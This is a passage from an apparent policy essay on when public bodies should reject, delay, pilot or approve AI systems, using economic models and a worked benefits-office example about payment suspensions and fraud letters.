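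*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that withdrawing an AI system is harder than organisations expect. It recommends that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to test it for police work. It predicts that testing will never catch up with use once officers depend on a system and managers have spent the money and publicly promised savings. Amsterdam did withdraw a system, but only one it was still piloting.

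There is an opposite argument, that waiting prevents an organisation from discovering harm. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a government that is unsure whether a technology is harmful. Suppose using it for one period brings a benefit of 1, and does damage of 3 if it is harmful. Over two periods, a safe technology gains 2. A harmful one loses 2 in the first period, after which the government stops it. Launching is therefore worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 50%. If the government couldn't learn from the first period, it should launch only if the chance were below 33%. (The draft's general formula for the 50% threshold has a wrong sign, but its own payoffs give this figure.)

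If the government can't undo a launch, the same payoffs justify launching everywhere only when the chance of harm is below 20%. Between 20% and about 38%, it should launch on a limited scale, which exposes fewer people while still giving it some chance of noticing harm. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also favour gradual adoption when a technology may be hard to reverse. They assume that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, which makes waiting more attractive.

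Both models concern whole economies, but they show that a single office needs to ask whether it can learn about the harm without causing it. Gans finds that learning is no reason to launch early if laboratory tests would reveal the same problems. The benefits office can test its letters and reviewers while payments continue, so it doesn't need to suspend anyone's money to learn whether they work.

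### Waiting for better predictions

Organisations often delay to collect more data. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows how this can backfire when the purpose is to help people before something bad happens to them. Suppose a housing programme wants to find 100 tenants who each have a 30% chance of eviction every month. If it spends three months improving its predictions, about 66 of the tenants will have been evicted before it acts.

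The people at greatest risk are the easiest to identify from rough data, and they are the first to drop out. Those who remain are more alike, so the programme can become worse at ranking them even as its prediction for each person improves. In the model, acting early is better when risks are very unequal or when the budget covers many people. If the help always works, the best time to give it is rarely later than halfway through the period. Shirali and colleagues do not recommend early or late action for any particular programme, and their argument doesn't extend to suspending payments, because suspending someone's payments too early harms them.

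An organisation may also wait because it expects better technology. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm choosing between deploying AI, piloting it and waiting. Faster progress can make full deployment less attractive now if the firm would be stuck with a system that benefits little from later improvements. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the model includes profits for the firm deploying AI but not harm to other people. The model still gives organisations a good reason to avoid a five-year contract for software that may be out of date within a year.

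### When a delay becomes a rejection

A delay makes sense only while a repair has a good enough chance of working, and each failed attempt is some evidence that the next will fail too. Suppose a repaired system would be worth £360,000 over three years, and each attempt costs £50,000. Another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 14%. The engineers think there is an even chance that the defect is fixable, and that an attempt on a fixable defect succeeds half the time. The first attempt then has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. The organisation should reject the system after two failures, unless someone has learned something that raises the odds.

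Some defects call for rejecting a system without trying to repair it. There may be no test that could show the defect is gone, as with prompt injection in a system that can change payments. The objection may also be unrelated to performance. For example, if no law allows the office to suspend payments automatically, it would still lack that authority with a more accurate model.

### The decision record

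The organisation should write its decision down in a form that limits what it can do later. The record needs to cover five things.

The power to say no should belong to a named person whose budget and career don't depend on the launch. Caetano and colleagues concluded from discussions with risk and compliance staff that many organisations tacitly reward people for under-reporting risk. A different person should answer for the results after launch. The telecoms company One New Zealand, for example, doesn't deploy an AI agent unless it has a named owner in the business.

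*A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for developers of medical AI, recommends a formal, documented meeting at which leaders decide whether a system is good enough. If it isn't, the team updates its metrics and tries again, which could let the team lower its standards. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) guards against this by having the business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on thresholds before they see any results.

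An organisation can set a minimum and a target for each measure, then judge the system by the less favourable end of the margin of error. Suppose the benefits office requires reviewers to clear at least 60% of sound claims, with a target of 70%. If they clear 80 of 100 sound claims in a test, they meet the target even at the low end of the margin. If they clear 73, the true rate could be as low as 64%, which is above the minimum but below the target. The office could then go ahead only if it added checks or started on a smaller scale, and set a date for reaching the target.

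Approval should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. A delay should become a rejection if nobody has fixed the defect by the deadline. A change of model should also end the approval, because the organisation tested the old one.

The record should state the conditions for reopening the decision. For a delay, these are the defect to be fixed and the test that will show it has been fixed. For a rejection, the condition is a new fact that would justify reconsidering, specified in advance so that a supplier can't reopen the question with a better sales presentation.

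The triggers for withdrawing the system should be thresholds on numbers that staff already collect, and the system should switch off automatically when one is reached. If a manager has to call a meeting first, the system will keep running until then.

### The benefits office decides

The office has three proposals. The head of appeals, who does not report to the fraud department, can refuse any of them.

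| | Suspend payments on an AI flag | Send letters on an AI flag | Send letters on a simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Reject | Delay, then pilot | Go ahead |
| Evidence required | A law permitting it, and proof that it does better than letters | 59 randomly chosen letters give every reason for the flag, staff trace all 40 planted errors, and the price is £144,000 or less | The same tests of letters and records, passed before launch |
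| Expiry | None | Becomes a rejection after six months | One year |
| Reopen if | Both kinds of evidence exist | The supplier passes the tests in time | The office wants to renew |
| Withdraw if | Not applicable | During the pilot, anyone loses money without a review | Anyone loses money without a review, or cases wait over a month |

The office rejects automatic suspension because nobody reviews a claim before the claimant loses money, and because a better model wouldn't make suspension preferable to sending letters. Sending letters identifies the same irregular claims without the £600 of harm to each person wrongly flagged. At the present error rates, suspension would have to save about £1,840 more on each irregular claim than a letter does to match letters, and a letter saves only £1,200 in total.

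The decision is closer for the AI system. At a price of £300,000 a year, it is worth £36,000 less than the simple rule. At £144,000 it would be worth more than the rule, provided that it finds 220 extra irregular claims a year. The pilot of 2,000 claims that the office first considered would be too small to show this. With 40 irregular claims in the pilot, the office would expect the AI system to find 32 and the rule 28, and a difference of four could easily appear or disappear by chance.

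The office could get a clearer answer from a two-month pilot, running both methods on 20,000 claims and sending a letter whenever either one flagged a claim. It would expect the AI system to find 320 irregular claims and the rule to find 283. Compared with using the rule alone, the pilot would cost at most £39,000 in extra letters and £24,000 for the software, and recover about £44,000 more. The net cost would be about £19,000, so the pilot is worthwhile if there is at least a one in six chance of gaining £120,000 in the following year.

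The simple rule can start before the AI system, but it needs an audit trail and clear letters just as much, since Robodebt was a simple rule too. It also needs a reviewer to examine the file of anyone who doesn't reply to a letter before their payments are stopped. If one in ten of the 7,800 people who get a letter each year doesn't reply, there will be 780 files to examine. At 45 minutes each, that takes 585 hours, which one reviewer can manage.

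### Paperwork and blocked systems

Manufacturers have long used similar checkpoints, called gates, when developing products. But *Gates Types and Their Components*, in the PDMA Handbook of product development, describes gate decisions as the weakest part of the process. The consultancy McKinsey observes that when gates rarely delay or halt funding, people treat them as formalities because they have little reason to prepare for a real decision.

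The benefits office could easily end up with the same problem. Its best protection is to make payment depend on the decision, for instance by paying the supplier only after the head of appeals has signed. It should also publish how many proposals it has refused or delayed. Forty approvals in a row could mean that the proposals were excellent or that the review is too lax. The office could test the review by submitting an old proposal with a known fault and seeing whether anyone stops it.

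Making the gate stricter means rejecting more adequate systems. If a system must pass five independent tests, and each wrongly fails an adequate system 5% of the time, the office will turn away 23% of adequate systems. With 20 such tests, it will turn away 64%. This is a strong reason to keep vetoes for the few conditions that nothing else can replace, and to handle the rest by comparing costs and benefits.

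Letting suppliers retake a failed test would help good systems pass, but it would also help bad ones. A system with a 10% chance of passing by luck has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The office should therefore allow another attempt only after the supplier has changed something relevant, and should use new test cases.

Even a correct veto makes people wait longer for a system that might help them. The children in the Philippine schools waited more than six months while adults arranged access to data. The PDMA Handbook describes a flexible gate that lets some slow tasks continue before a project has met every criterion. The benefits office could do the same by negotiating data agreements and training reviewers while the supplier fixes its letters, as long as no claimant's payment depends on the system in the meantime.
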